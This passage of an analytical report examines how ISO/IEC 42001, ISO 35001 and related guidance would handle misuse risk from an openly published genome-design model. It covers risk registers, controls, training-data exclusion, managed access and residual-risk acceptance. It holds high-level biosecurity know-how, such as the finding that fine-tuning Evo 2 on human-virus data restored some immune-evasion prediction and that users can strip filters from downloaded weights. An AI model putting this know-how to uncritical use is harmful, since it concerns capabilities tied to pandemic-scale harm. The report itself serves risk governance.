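NIST has matched the desired outcomes in its AI risk framework with the clauses and annexes of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, which suggests where a biological test could fit in the standard. It paired regular evaluation of a system for safety risks with clause 8.2 on risk assessment and the Annex B guidance on verification and validation, among other items. It paired estimating the likelihood and size of each impact, using evidence such as past uses, public incident reports and outside feedback, with clause 6.1.2 and the guidance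 on impact assessment. A pairing shows only that two passages cover similar ground, and clause 6.1.2, for instance, does not mention incident reports. The example developer could reasonably put a test for dangerous capabilities under verification and validation, but it would have to find or design the test.

### Lists of AI risk sources

Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 lists possible AI objectives and sources of risk in about three pages. The annex is informative, so an organisation can ignore it. The companion guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, also describes common objectives and risk sources in annexes (ISO/IEC, 2024). The exact wording of both lists is in the paid texts, but the risk sources include data, transparency and the level of automation.

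Some of this helps with a genome model. If the example developer cannot tell which viral sequences are in its training data, it will struggle to judge what the model has learned about viruses. But such lists mostly describe ways a system can fail its users, who may include attackers. Fixing the data, documenting the model and making its predictions more reliable would remove several entries from the register but also make the model more useful to an attacker.

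Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, observe that ISO/IEC 42001 has no technical taxonomy of AI failures and no way to score a system's exposure to them. They think the writers of such standards omit these deliberately, to give organisations flexibility. They instead sort AI vulnerabilities into 29 groups, based on more than 1,200 recorded incidents. This is a sensible way to identify common failures in chatbots and hiring tools, but it probably works less well for a rare and very large harm, which may have left few or no incidents to count.

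### De Haro's risk assessment for AI in synthetic biology

A biosafety adviser who wanted something more specific could turn to De Haro (2024), in *Biosecurity Risk Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Synthetic Biology*. De Haro, who works in environmental health and safety at the California Institute of Technology, adapted the kind of assessment that biosafety staff already do to AI tools, and describes the result as the first of its kind in the literature. It has seven steps:

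1. Identify the AI application and the experiments it will support.
2. Look up the risks of that application.
3. Check the AI system for vulnerabilities.
4. Rate the system's maturity and its degree of automation.
5. Determine the possible consequences and assign a risk level to each.
6. Develop and carry out measures to reduce the risks.
7. Monitor the system and review the assessment regularly.

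The table for step 2 rates 13 applications. Designing new genes from scratch is rated "very high", with a note that it is difficult to achieve, while protein design is rated moderate and vaccine development low. Step 3 uses a list of five vulnerabilities: data privacy and security, data quality and bias, transparency, reliability, and theft of data or intellectual property. For automation, De Haro uses a seven-degree scale from ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary that ISO/IEC 42001 also uses. Finally, the assessor places each risk on a chart of likelihood against consequences.

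Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 and its lists of risk sources, the method starts with a biological question. The example developer could usefully borrow the first two steps, but several of the ratings are hard to defend for misuse. De Haro set the applications' risk levels in consultation with experts in AI and biosecurity, and offers them as starting points that users can adapt. The paper does not report how many experts took part or where they disagreed. An assessor might think that vaccine design deserves more than "low" because it draws on knowledge of how viruses evade immunity, but would have no evidence to weigh against the rating.

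The maturity scale is a bigger problem. It rates "emerging" and "obsolete" systems as high risk and "current" ones, defined as the most advanced available, as low risk. This is reasonable for the risk that a crude or neglected tool will mislead an honest scientist, but roughly the wrong way round for the risk of an attacker, because the best model is likely to be the most helpful one. The five vulnerabilities also omit the ability to help somebody cause harm.

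De Haro's definitions of low and high risk also overlap. Low risk covers incidents that are "either very unlikely to occur" or negligible in their impact, while high risk covers those with a significant likelihood "or potential for considerable impact". Read literally, a very unlikely catastrophe counts as low risk but could also count as high. Deliberate misuse of a genome model fits both definitions.

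De Haro applied the method to ChatGPT 4.0 and gave it a low overall rating. The assessment of its biological abilities relied largely on the chatbot's responses to questions. The chatbot declined to help with weapons and could not design genes or run experiments. De Haro could not assess three of the five vulnerabilities (privacy, data quality and reliability), and rated transparency a moderate risk and data theft a low one. The system's maturity and degree of automation were both rated moderate. De Haro rated the possible consequences as low because the chatbot could not operate biological design tools. The paper gives no explicit rule for combining these scores, and it is not obvious why the overall rating is low when three of its components are moderate.

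Little of this would apply to the example developer. A genome model refuses requests only if somebody builds a filter around it, and people who download the weights can remove the filter. The point about design tools also became outdated quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the language model Claude has autonomously designed new proteins that bind to chosen targets, and that laboratory experiments validated the designs. In fairness to De Haro, the seventh step calls for frequent reassessment, and anyone who followed it would have revised the rating by now.

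### Capability taxonomies from 2026

Two publications from 2026 give more specific guidance on what a developer should look for. In their review, Chan and colleagues rank biological AI capabilities roughly from simplest to most advanced: predicting a structure or function, improving an existing sequence, designing a working protein, generating a gene, producing a genome-length sequence, constructing a viable organism, and generating an organism with hazardous properties. They treat these as distinct achievements because novelty alone does not make a sequence dangerous. To cause large-scale harm, a biological agent would probably need further traits such as transmissibility or resistance to medical treatment, and they recommend that evaluators concentrate on capabilities linked to such harm.

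The ranking lets the example developer describe its model in a way that the term "foreseeable misuse" does not. Researchers have used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and sixteen of the phages were viable. According to the review, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that researchers then built and validated. A genome model of this type may therefore rank high on the list but still some way below the top.

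*BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks by what an attacker is trying to do. Its taxonomy, laid out like the matrices that cybersecurity teams use to classify attacks, has 10 stages, called tactics, and 22 techniques. The stages run from reconnaissance through experimental design, scaling up and evading safeguards to deployment and what follows it. The paper argues that frameworks based on pathogen identity, access to materials or legal categories are a poor fit for AI, because the main concern is that AI lowers the barriers of knowledge and planning. This criticism does not name ISO 35001, but the standard's definitions are based on material in much the way the paper criticises.

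BioVeil MATRIX is a taxonomy for language models and agents (systems that plan and use tools by themselves). Several of its techniques, such as summarising literature, have little to do with a model that outputs DNA. The ranking by Chan and colleagues is therefore the better first list for the example developer, and BioVeil MATRIX is more useful for considering how someone might combine the genome model with other tools. The review also distinguishes lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states, which fits the definition of a threat in ISO 35001. A lone actor may have a motive and a copy of the weights but no laboratory skill, whereas a well-resourced group may gain relatively little from the model because it is already highly capable.

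Neither taxonomy contains a threshold above which a model is too dangerous to publish. Chan and colleagues say that developers and policymakers have not set clear, consistently applied boundaries around the riskiest capabilities. The review also cites a survey that covered 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones in detail. Of the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, and the survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was. If developers were identifying potential misuse and acting on it before release, one would expect some correlation.

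### The example developer's register

A *hazard register* lists what could go wrong and how serious an organisation considers each hazard. The middle column of the table shows what the example developer might write if it voluntarily used the definitions in ISO 35001. The right-hand column follows the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

| Part of the register | Borrowing the terms of ISO 35001 | Following ISO/IEC 42001 |
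|---|---|---|
| Sources of harm | Organisms or toxins that a user makes with the model's help | Anything that affects the AI objectives, plus foreseeable misuse |
| People who might cause it | Outsiders and insiders with motive, means and opportunity | No required categories |
| Who or what suffers | People, animals, plants, the environment, property | The organisation, individuals, groups, societies |
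| Likelihood | Part of the definition of biorisk | "Realistic likelihood", where applicable |
| Typical entries | Deliberate misuse of a design; theft of unpublished weights | Poor data, unreliable predictions, unclear documentation; general misuse |
| Biological capabilities to test | None named in the public text | None named |

A thorough company would use both columns and add the missing capabilities from the taxonomies. For each capability, it would record who might plausibly exploit it, what else that person would need, and what evidence supports the rating. One entry might cover improving existing sequences, and another might cover designs so unlike known sequences that a DNA producer's screening could miss them. A third should cover later training by users, because a company that assesses only the model as released will miss capabilities added this way. Chan and colleagues describe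 an experiment with Evo 2, whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants that evade immunity.

The example developer could also write a single entry: "Users could apply the model to harmful ends. Consequence: severe. Likelihood: very low, because they would need a laboratory. Level of risk: low." If backed by a documented process, this entry would largely meet the wording of clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.4. It covers a foreseeable misuse, a consequence for society and a likelihood, and gives a risk level that the company can compare with its risk criteria.

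An auditor might object that the likelihood estimate is a guess. The company could correctly reply that the evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with such models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Both studies tested language models on novices, so they provide little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a genome model. The auditor could still press the company on whether its results are "valid", or ask why it ran no test of its own, but the clauses do not specify how much testing is enough.

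The standard also gives developers a mild incentive to keep the entry short. They must document each risk they identify and reflect it in the statement of applicability, so a developer that looks hard for dangerous capabilities has more work to do and more to explain to an auditor than one that writes a short entry.

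## Mitigation: the controls each standard supplies

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company chooses its controls in response to the risks it has found, and a low risk needs little treatment. A developer that writes only a short entry about misuse will therefore probably adopt few controls. ISO 35001 gives a laboratory a fixed list of subjects to consider, and most of these have a rough counterpart at a model developer until it publishes its model's weights.

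### Choosing controls under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk", which can be a process, policy, device or practice. A locked server room counts, and so does a decision to leave viral genomes out of the training data. Under clause 6.1.3, a company chooses among such measures roughly as follows:

1. Select options for treating the risks.
2. Determine all the controls needed to carry out those options.
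3. Compare these controls with Annex A, to verify that no necessary control is missing.
4. Identify any necessary controls that Annex A lacks, and consider the guidance in Annex B.
5. Produce the statement of applicability and a treatment plan, which designated managers must approve.

The clause does not list the treatment options, but NIST pairs it with an item in its own framework that mentions mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting a risk. The example developer could avoid most of the misuse risk by keeping its model's weights private, or mitigate it by changing what the model learns. Transferring the risk would achieve little because an insurer could only pay for the damage after an attack.

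Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company draws up its own list of controls and then checks it against Annex A, so a developer of genome models can put biological measures first. The company must justify leaving out any Annex A control, but it does not have to explain why it left out a biological measure that Annex A does not mention.

A low risk rating also makes exclusions easier to defend. In the statement of applicability, a developer can justify leaving out a control on the grounds that the risk assessment shows no need for it and no outside rule requires it. The example developer might write "Event logs: excluded, because we do not host the model" and "Data provenance: included, because we must know which viral sequences we trained on". Both entries are reasonable, and a funder could learn a lot from them. The company must make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate",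 but the clause does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

### The 38 controls in Annex A

NIST's comparison lists the controls by their Annex B numbers, and counting them confirms the total of 38, in nine groups. NIST worked from the final draft, but the consultancy RiskProfs gives the same totals for the published standard. The last column of the table lists ways the example developer might use each group.

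| Group | Controls | Subjects | Possible use for the genome model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.2 | 3 | AI policy, its fit with other policies, its review | Commit to limiting misuse |
| A.3 | 2 | Roles; reporting of concerns | Let staff object to a release |
| A.4 | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing resources and people | Record where the weights are |
| A.5 | 4 | Impact assessment for individuals, groups and societies | Assess foreseeable misuse |
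| A.6 | 9 | Development, testing, deployment, monitoring, technical documents, event logs | Test capabilities and set conditions for release |
| A.7 | 5 | Acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation of data | Find and exclude sensitive sequences |
| A.8 | 4 | Information for users and others, outside reports, incidents | Receive reports of misuse |
| A.9 | 3 | Responsible use and intended use | State which uses are acceptable |
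| A.10 | 3 | Shared responsibilities, suppliers, customers | Check who receives the model |

None of the 38 control titles in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 mentions biology, misuse or model weights. The title that comes closest to covering publication is "AI system deployment". NIST's framework calls for a decision on whether to proceed with developing or deploying a system, and NIST maps that decision to several Annex A controls, including those on intended use and on verification and validation. A developer can therefore combine Annex A controls to make a proper release decision, but no single control is devoted to that decision.

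Several controls, such as monitoring and event logs, are designed for developers that run the system themselves. A company that publishes its model's weights can justifiably exclude the logs, so its statement of applicability could list fewer controls than that of a more cautious competitor.

### The operational requirements of ISO 35001

Clause 6.1.3 of ISO 35001 is titled "Risk mitigation", and clause 8 covers all the daily running of a laboratory. The wording of both is only in the paid text, but the ISO contents list shows roughly how long they are. Clause 6.1.3 begins on the same page as the next two headings. Clause 8 takes up less than four pages, and six of its ten parts begin on a single page. The companion guide, ISO/TS 7446, has about 37 pages on the same subjects. Requirements this brief probably leave most of the detail to the laboratory.

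The guide also has annexes on strategies for reducing biorisk and on enhanced measures for high-biorisk activities. ISO/IEC 42001 has no annex of stricter measures for dangerous systems, not even an advisory one.

*Implementation of a Biorisk Management System in Armenia for ISO 35001:2019 Certification* shows how the clauses worked in practice at one laboratory. A consultant scored the laboratory against 14 items in clause 8 and found that it met two, needed to improve on twelve and failed none. The building already had keycard doors, video surveillance, fingerprint access to the most worrying pathogens and software for tracking its biological agents. But the laboratory scored worst on hazard identification and risk assessment, because it had not assessed its biorisks.

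The laboratory had most of its controls before it had formally assessed the risks they were meant to address. The consultant recommended basing both the inventory review and the transport rules on a formal risk assessment. The laboratory also lacked a documented requirement to verify that its existing controls worked. It had managed until then because laboratories have inherited sensible habits from decades of accidents. A genome-model company has no such tradition, so if its risk assessment is poor, it will have few customary controls to make up for it.

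*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* also reports that ISO 35001 requires laboratories to verify that their measures work, for example by confirming that no further incidents occur. (The review's clause numbers differ from those in the standard's contents list, so it is more reliable on the subjects the standard covers than on its exact wording.) Checking for further incidents is useful for spills, which happen often enough to count, but nearly useless for the misuse of a genome model, because several years without a known attack would be likely whether or not the controls worked.

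### From laboratory controls to model controls

The example developer could use the laboratory's list as a prompt for its own. The third column of the table gives the nearest control title in ISO/IEC 42001.

| Laboratory control in ISO 35001 | Counterpart for a model | Nearest title in ISO/IEC 42001 | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials inventory (8.5) | Register of models, weights and training data | Resource documentation | Yes, until release |
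| Physical security (8.4) | Security of unpublished weights | None specific to weights | Yes, until release, but digital security matters more |
| Personnel reliability (7.2.2) | Limits on which staff can copy or publish weights | Human resources; AI roles and responsibilities | Largely, until release |
| Transport (8.10) | Release of the weights | AI system deployment | No, unless the company chooses the recipients |
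| Decommissioning (8.2) | Withdrawal of the model | AI system operation and monitoring | For a hosted model, but not for published weights |
| Emergency planning (8.9) | Incident response | Communication of incidents | Partly: the company can warn people but cannot contain a published model |

Of the ISO 35001 controls, the inventory applies best to model developers. ISO's guide divides this work into deciding what to include, recording changes, assessing the security of the inventory and verifying it. The example developer's inventory would cover the final weights, intermediate versions saved during training, backups and any copies held by contractors. The company should also record who can open each copy, since the review includes access restrictions and audit trails in inventory control. None of this is difficult, though small companies may find it tedious.

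Personnel reliability is harder to ensure in a company of 30 people. The review describes programmes that monitor behaviour and teach staff how others could misuse their work. The example developer could teach its staff this and require two people to approve any copying of the weights. But the same few engineers may choose the training data, run the tests and hold the passwords, so they would largely be checking one another.

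Transport is the weakest analogy. A laboratory sends a package to a particular recipient and can check beforehand that the recipient is expecting the material and can handle it. A company that publishes model weights has no particular recipient to check. If it sent the weights only to institutions that it had vetted and that had signed an agreement, the comparison would work fairly well, at least until one of them passed the file on.

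ISO's guide defines decommissioning as a documented review process to remove a component, system or facility "from active service". A company that hosts its model can do this in an afternoon. Once the weights are public, the company can delete its own copies and take down the download page, but the model will remain in service wherever somebody has kept a copy. NIST's comparison suggests that ISO/IEC 42001 has little on decommissioning, because the comparison matches the phasing out of AI systems to just one control, on operation and monitoring.

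Emergency planning is still worthwhile after a model's release, though the plan will be shorter because the developer cannot contain the model the way a laboratory can seal a room. ISO 35001 has separate headings for emergency scenarios, training, exercises and contingency plans. The example developer could rehearse what to do if a researcher reported an alarming capability: whom to call, what to tell DNA producers and whether to delay the next model.

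### Why published weights cannot be recalled

Most of the laboratory controls in the table depend on the organisation still holding the dangerous material or knowing who does. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) concludes that developers cannot effectively monitor or control how a model is used once it is open. Rivera, who is generally sympathetic to open science, wrote the paper at EBRC, a US engineering biology consortium.

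Organisms can also multiply once shared, as model weights can, so a laboratory that has sent a strain to a colleague abroad cannot be sure of getting every descendant back. But growing an organism takes equipment, skill and time, which copying a file does not, and a legitimate recipient has its own inventory and locks. A laboratory that loses one sample can also still protect the rest, whereas guarding the other copies of a model's weights is pointless once one copy is public.

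This makes timing the main issue for the example developer. Rivera divides a model's development into five stages: collecting the training data, initial training, further training (fine-tuning), evaluation and deployment. If the developer intends to release the model openly, Rivera expects measures taken before deployment to be the most robust.

### Leaving data out of training

Some developers exclude sensitive training data so that the model learns less about dangerous organisms. This is one of the few measures available to a company that plans to publish its model's weights. The genome model Evo's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out proteins unique to viruses, along with other sequences resembling potentially concerning proteins.

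Rivera reports that neither exclusion significantly harmed the model's general performance. ESM3-open was significantly worse at predicting viral fitness (roughly, how well a virus with a given mutation would do) than ESM3-small, a version trained without the filtering. The measure therefore had the intended effect on the model as released. The results do not show how much harder an attacker's work became, which a funder would want to know.

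Two models are also a small sample. Experts interviewed for a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, thought that limiting the training data could weaken a model in general and on particular tasks, especially where data are already scarce. Vaccine developers need some of the same viral data, so excluding it hinders their work even when it succeeds as a safeguard. Users who have the weights can sometimes undo such safeguards, so Rivera considers data filtering effective only when combined with control over access to the finished model.

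### Managed access and staged release

*Managed access* means the developer controls who can use a model and how, usually by running it on its own servers. In 2024, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) proposed a shared platform for this purpose, along with screening of new designs and labels that would let DNA producers see where a design came from. NTI presented these as pilot projects and said very few safeguards existed at the time.

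Rivera argues that managed access is not yet a proportionate measure for biological design models, partly because universities build many of them and few academic groups could pay for servers and staff to run them for outsiders. Restrictions also annoy legitimate users. When *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, without the model's code, a group of researchers complained in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had been refused the code and that a limit of ten submissions a day prevented proper evaluation. They also warned that other scientists might waste effort rebuilding the model.

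The objection about cost applies less to the example developer, which already pays for enough computing to train a genome model. Rivera's other objections apply more widely. Developers are not necessarily equipped to judge which applicants are trustworthy, and experts have not agreed on which capabilities would justify restrictions. Training compute is a poor substitute for that agreement. AlphaFold 3 took roughly 600 times as much compute to train as RFDiffusion, which can design entirely new proteins. A US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold for biological models that would have covered AlphaFold 3 but not RFDiffusion.

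For riskier models in future, Rivera suggests public computing facilities with different levels of access. All of Us, a US health-data programme, shows how vetting could work. Before researchers can see its more detailed data, their institution must accept responsibility for them by contract, and they must complete training, pass an exam and agree to a code of conduct. They need approval only once, but they describe each new project. The example developer could copy most of this without judging every applicant's character for itself.

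Staged release, which starts with a few vetted users, is a compromise. Rivera cites a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI that recommends it as another way to get the benefits of open weights, but that report concerns the most advanced general AI models. If the last stage is publication, staging only delays the point after which the company cannot reverse the release.

### Screening users and outputs

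A company that hosts its model can also check each request or result. Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) say in *BioFirewall* that safeguards at the design stage have so far been recommendations, not deployed systems. They built a screen for software that plans changes to the human genome. The screen allows a plan, refuses it or flags it for review, based on factors such as what DNA it would insert, where the DNA would go and whether the change would be heritable.

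In one test, the best classifier caught 72% of harmless stand-ins for toxins (a wide 95% confidence interval, from 43% to 89%) and wrongly flagged about 1% of benign sequences. The released screen uses a simpler method. Language models did not screen the sequences reliably, so a developer should not rely on a chatbot for screening.

The screen refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but all of them came from three templates. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues report that the true rate of wrongful refusal could be as high as about 1% if the plans count as independent, or 63% if only the templates do. Their screen also leaves DNA producers to check pathogen sequences, so the results are little evidence of how well a similar check would work on a genome model's viral designs.

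### How many developers take such measures

There is little evidence on uptake. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) collects between 10 and 20 examples of statements and practices from developers of biological design tools and other AI models. Its examples come from a search for developers that had something to say about biosecurity, so they cannot show how common such measures are. They do show what developers count as biosecurity action. Of the eight types in the repository, only curating the training data directly changes a model. The others include acknowledging that the model could be misused, consulting experts, evaluating the model and publishing the results.

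AlphaFold 3 is the repository's worked example. Its developers acknowledged the risk, involved experts, evaluated the model and consulted the community, including more than 50 specialists. The repository lists access separately, as a secure server that requires users to log in. This is a fairly serious effort by a large company, and a university group could not easily match it.

Many protein designers have made more general promises. By April 2025, a statement of ten commitments on responsible AI for protein design had 186 signatories. At a workshop that January on putting the commitments into practice, several participants argued that designs become hazardous only when somebody builds them. Rivera accepts that attackers would currently have to test many designs to find one that works, but expects better models to reduce the testing needed. The survey found most of the potentially dangerous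 biological tools fully open, which suggests that promises have not yet led to much restriction.

### No minimum effect

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the public part of ISO 35001 sets a minimum amount by which controls must reduce a risk. Both define effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so a company that plans little can be fully effective. Novossiolova and colleagues describe ISO 35001 as a "performance-based standard", but it defines a process for managing risks.

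ISO/IEC warns in a note, taken from ISO's general risk standard, that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". ISO/IEC 42001 therefore requires a company to plan how it will evaluate its actions and to verify that its treatment plan works, but it lets the company choose how to measure success. Suppose the example developer plans to remove a list of viral genomes from its training data, and does so. An auditor can confirm the removal. But if the plan does not specify what the model should then be unable to do, the control has achieved its planned result even if the model's ability to design viruses has barely changed.

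Laboratories have the same gap in their management standard but can fill it from other sources. The Armenian laboratory's building followed a US biosafety manual with detailed specifications for each level of containment, so people could check its facilities against specifications its own managers had not written. Developers of biological design models have no equivalent manual. Rivera wants the US government to work with outside experts to define the capabilities of concern and the thresholds that should trigger further review. In the meantime, the example developer could set its own target, such as a specified drop in performance at predicting viral fitness compared with an unfiltered model. An auditor could then check whether the model met the target, but not whether the specified drop was large enough.

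## Residual-risk acceptance

If no outside body can tell the example developer how far to reduce its model's dangerous abilities, someone inside the company has to decide. The company thereby accepts a *residual risk*, the risk that remains after it applies its controls. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the public part of ISO 35001 sets an upper limit on that risk, so a cautious developer and a reckless one can make opposite decisions about the same model and still hold the same certificate.

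### Who decides under ISO/IEC 42001

The company sets its risk criteria under clause 6.1.1 and compares the result of each risk assessment with those criteria under clause 6.1.2. Clause 6.1.3 requires it to obtain designated management's approval for the treatment plan and for accepting the residual AI risks. The company keeps records of how it assesses and treats risks, and of the results. Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements*, a vendor's summary, describes this as approval of how the company will manage "significant" risks, but the clause does not limit approval to those.

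The company designates the managers who approve residual risks. In a firm of 30 people, the founder who most wants to publish the weights may also set the criteria, supervise the assessment and sign the approval. Clause 6.1.3 does not require the founder to give reasons. It also does not expressly forbid accepting a risk above the company's own limit, though an auditor would surely ask about that.

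According to the compliance firm Speeki, the criteria reflect the organisation's own appetite for risk, and it can use qualitative or quantitative methods as long as the process is consistent and documented. For example, a company could accept every risk rated "medium" or lower if it had explained what "medium" meant.

NIST's risk framework is stricter on one point, because it expects a developer to demonstrate before deployment that a system's residual negative risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". Clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, which NIST pairs with this item, only requires the developer to carry out its risk assessments and keep the results. Under NIST's framework, too, the developer sets its own risk tolerance.

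Schellman's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) describes some risks that StackAware, a certified company, accepted. Schellman, a certification body, wrote it with StackAware, a client that advises companies on AI risk, so both had a commercial interest in presenting the process well. StackAware uses OpenAI's products, and a breach at OpenAI in early 2023 had shown that one customer's data could leak to another. StackAware lacked the leverage to negotiate a separate system, but it valued the products and accepted the risk of another leak.

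StackAware made an ordinary business decision to accept the risk because it could do little about it and wanted the benefits. But the example developer could give much the same reasons for accepting the risk of misuse, since it cannot control what people do with downloaded weights, and open models are useful to science.

### Who decides under ISO 35001

In its introduction to ISO 35001, ISO recommends "periodic assessment against risk criteria established by the organization" as a way to find areas for improvement, but an introduction contains no requirements. The decision to accept a risk presumably belongs in clause 6.1, but acceptance does not appear in the clause's headings and the wording is available only in the paid text. In its older agreement, CEN defines biorisk assessment as including the decision on whether a biorisk is acceptable, and ISO may have kept that arrangement.

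Clause 5.3 lists roles from top management to the biorisk management advisor, but its headings do not show which of them, if any, must sign for a residual risk. ISO's companion guide defines senior management as people with decision-making authority at departmental level, below top management. The guide also defines "acceptance criteria", but as limits that equipment and facilities must meet, such as those for a new ventilation system, not as criteria for accepting a biorisk.

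Laboratories that have checked themselves against the standard provide a little more detail. Lestari, Kadir and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of Bio-Risk Management System in a National Clinical and Medical Referral*, assessed eight Indonesian laboratories against a 202-item checklist. The laboratories scored 90.9% on planning but only 75% on leadership. Their committee had not documented its terms of reference or reported them to top management, and they had not yet appointed an advisor. To meet the standard, a laboratory should evidently put such authority in writing. *Implementation of a Biorisk Management System in Armenia for ISO 35001:2019 Certification* recommends rules to keep committee members independent.

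A note in CEN's agreement recommends that the biorisk management advisor have delegated authority to stop work. ISO/IEC 42001 does not name anyone with comparable power over a model's release.

The laboratory documents also provide only limited independence. ISO's guide defines a conflict of interest as one that can interfere with acting impartially "in the best interest of the organization". A founder whose shares would gain value from a popular release arguably has no conflict in that sense, because the company would gain too, though a member of the public might still see one.

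### Acceptance in ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO 31000, the general guidance on risk, covers acceptance more fully. It advises organisations to specify how much and what kind of risk they may take in relation to their objectives. They should set their criteria at the start of the assessment, considering their obligations and stakeholders' views, and keep the criteria under review. After treating a risk, they should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if not, treat it further. They should also document the remaining risk and tell decision-makers and other stakeholders about it.

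ISO/IEC 23894 adds that an organisation should consider its own AI knowledge and capacity when deciding how much risk to take. A genome company without a virologist therefore has reason to be cautious. Both documents are guidance, and readers who need the exact wording can find it in the editions ISO sells.

| Decision | ISO 35001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the risk criteria | The organisation, according to the introduction | The organisation (6.1.1) | The organisation, considering stakeholders' views |
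| Who compares the risk with them | Probably the organisation (6.1.2); wording in the paid text | The organisation (6.1.2, 8.2) | The organisation |
| Who approves the residual risk | Possibly one of the roles in 5.3; wording in the paid text | Managers whom the organisation designates (6.1.3) | Decision-makers in the organisation |
| What the organisation records | Wording in the paid text | Its assessment and treatment processes, and their results | The result of the evaluation and the remaining risk |

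As far as the public texts show, an organisation can make all these decisions without anyone else's consent. ISO 31000 calls for consulting stakeholders but does not require their agreement.

### An invented example with two companies

Suppose that two companies, A and B, have each trained the same genome model and are deciding whether to publish its weights. All the figures here are invented. Both companies estimate that a release would carry a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of contributing to an event that kills 100,000 people:

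1/100,000 × 100,000 deaths = 1 expected death a year

Company A's criteria allow up to 10 expected deaths a year, and it publishes the model's weights. Company B's criteria allow up to 0.01, and it does not publish them. Expected deaths are an average over many years. In almost every year nobody would die, but in a very rare year 100,000 people would.

Both companies can conform to ISO/IEC 42001, because each has set criteria, assessed the risk, compared it with those criteria and had a manager approve its plan. An auditor who strongly objected to A's limit would struggle to identify a requirement that A had breached.

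The estimate could easily be wrong. Suppose that the true figure is 100 times lower or 100 times higher, and that each company applies its own limit to it:

| True expected deaths a year | Company A (limit 10) | Company B (limit 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Publishing was within its limit | It could have published, since the risk is exactly at its limit |
| 1 | Publishing was within its limit | Withholding was correct |
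| 100 | It should have withheld the weights, since the risk is ten times its limit | Withholding was correct |

So an error in one direction makes A's decision wrong by its own criteria, and an error in the other makes B's wrong. If B learns that it was too cautious, it can still publish the weights, with some research delayed, whereas A cannot recall weights it has already released.

A's decision also depends on treating its best guess as certain. Suppose that A instead gives the high figure a 10% chance, the low figure a 10% chance and its original estimate the remaining 80%. The average is then:

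0.1 × 100 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 10.8 expected deaths a year

This exceeds A's limit, even though A still thinks 1 is by far the most likely figure. The high figure dominates the average because if 1 is too low by a factor of 100, the true figure is 99 deaths higher, whereas if 1 is too high by the same factor, the true figure is less than one death lower. Clause 6.1.2 does not specify whether a company should compare its best guess, its average or a pessimistic figure with its criteria, so A can choose the figure as well as the limit.

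A yearly limit for each company can also hide the total risk. If the risk from A's model stayed the same for 20 years, a single approval would lead to 20 expected deaths. If 100 companies each accepted 10 expected deaths a year, the total would be 1,000 a year without any of them exceeding its own criteria, and no company's management system is responsible for adding these up.

### When strangers bear the harm

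Letting an organisation set its own criteria makes good sense for risks that it largely bears itself. If StackAware tolerates too many data leaks, it will lose clients and probably money, so it has a strong reason to choose its limit carefully. It also knows better than a standards committee how much it would lose by giving up a supplier.

The example developer gets most of the commercial benefit of publishing its genome model but bears almost none of the risk. If a pandemic's victims were spread evenly among the world's roughly 8 billion people, the company's 30 employees would account for about one in 270 million of the expected deaths. Nearly everyone else at risk would have no say in the limit. Conscientious founders might still choose company B's limit, but a competitor with company A's limit could then publish first and win the users.

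Some of the guidance on residual risk also leaves out people who neither acquire nor use the AI system. One item in NIST's framework calls for documenting residual risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users", which doesn't include other people who catch a disease that a user made. Another item recommends consulting affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the company's own tolerance helps determine whether the people at risk are consulted. ISO/IEC 42001 is better in this respect because its impact assessment covers societies, although the company still compares the result with its own risk limit.

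Laboratory accidents reach outsiders too. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* describes a 2019 brucellosis outbreak in Lanzhou, China, that followed the use of expired disinfectants. The bacteria spread through the air to laboratory staff and the surrounding communities, and the city's health authority reported 10,528 cases by the end of November 2020. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a damaged wastewater pipe at a high-containment facility in the United Kingdom and caused an outbreak. Lestari and colleagues mention laboratory staff in China who caught SARS in 2004 and passed it on. The self-set criteria in ISO 35001 therefore have the same weakness in principle.

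In practice, laboratories have two partial safeguards that a model developer lacks. Their staff are usually closest to the danger, so they have reason to object to a lax limit. Many laboratories also need an outside authority's permission to operate. According to the review, laboratories in Canada must renew their licences every year and those in Australia every three years, while England grants permanent ones.

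Laboratories can also use official *risk groups*, which separately rate a pathogen's danger to the individual and to the community. Group 3 is high risk to the individual but low risk to the community, and group 4 is high risk to both. The group does not automatically determine the precautions, but it gives a laboratory and its regulator a common starting point, whereas no such groups exist for genome models.

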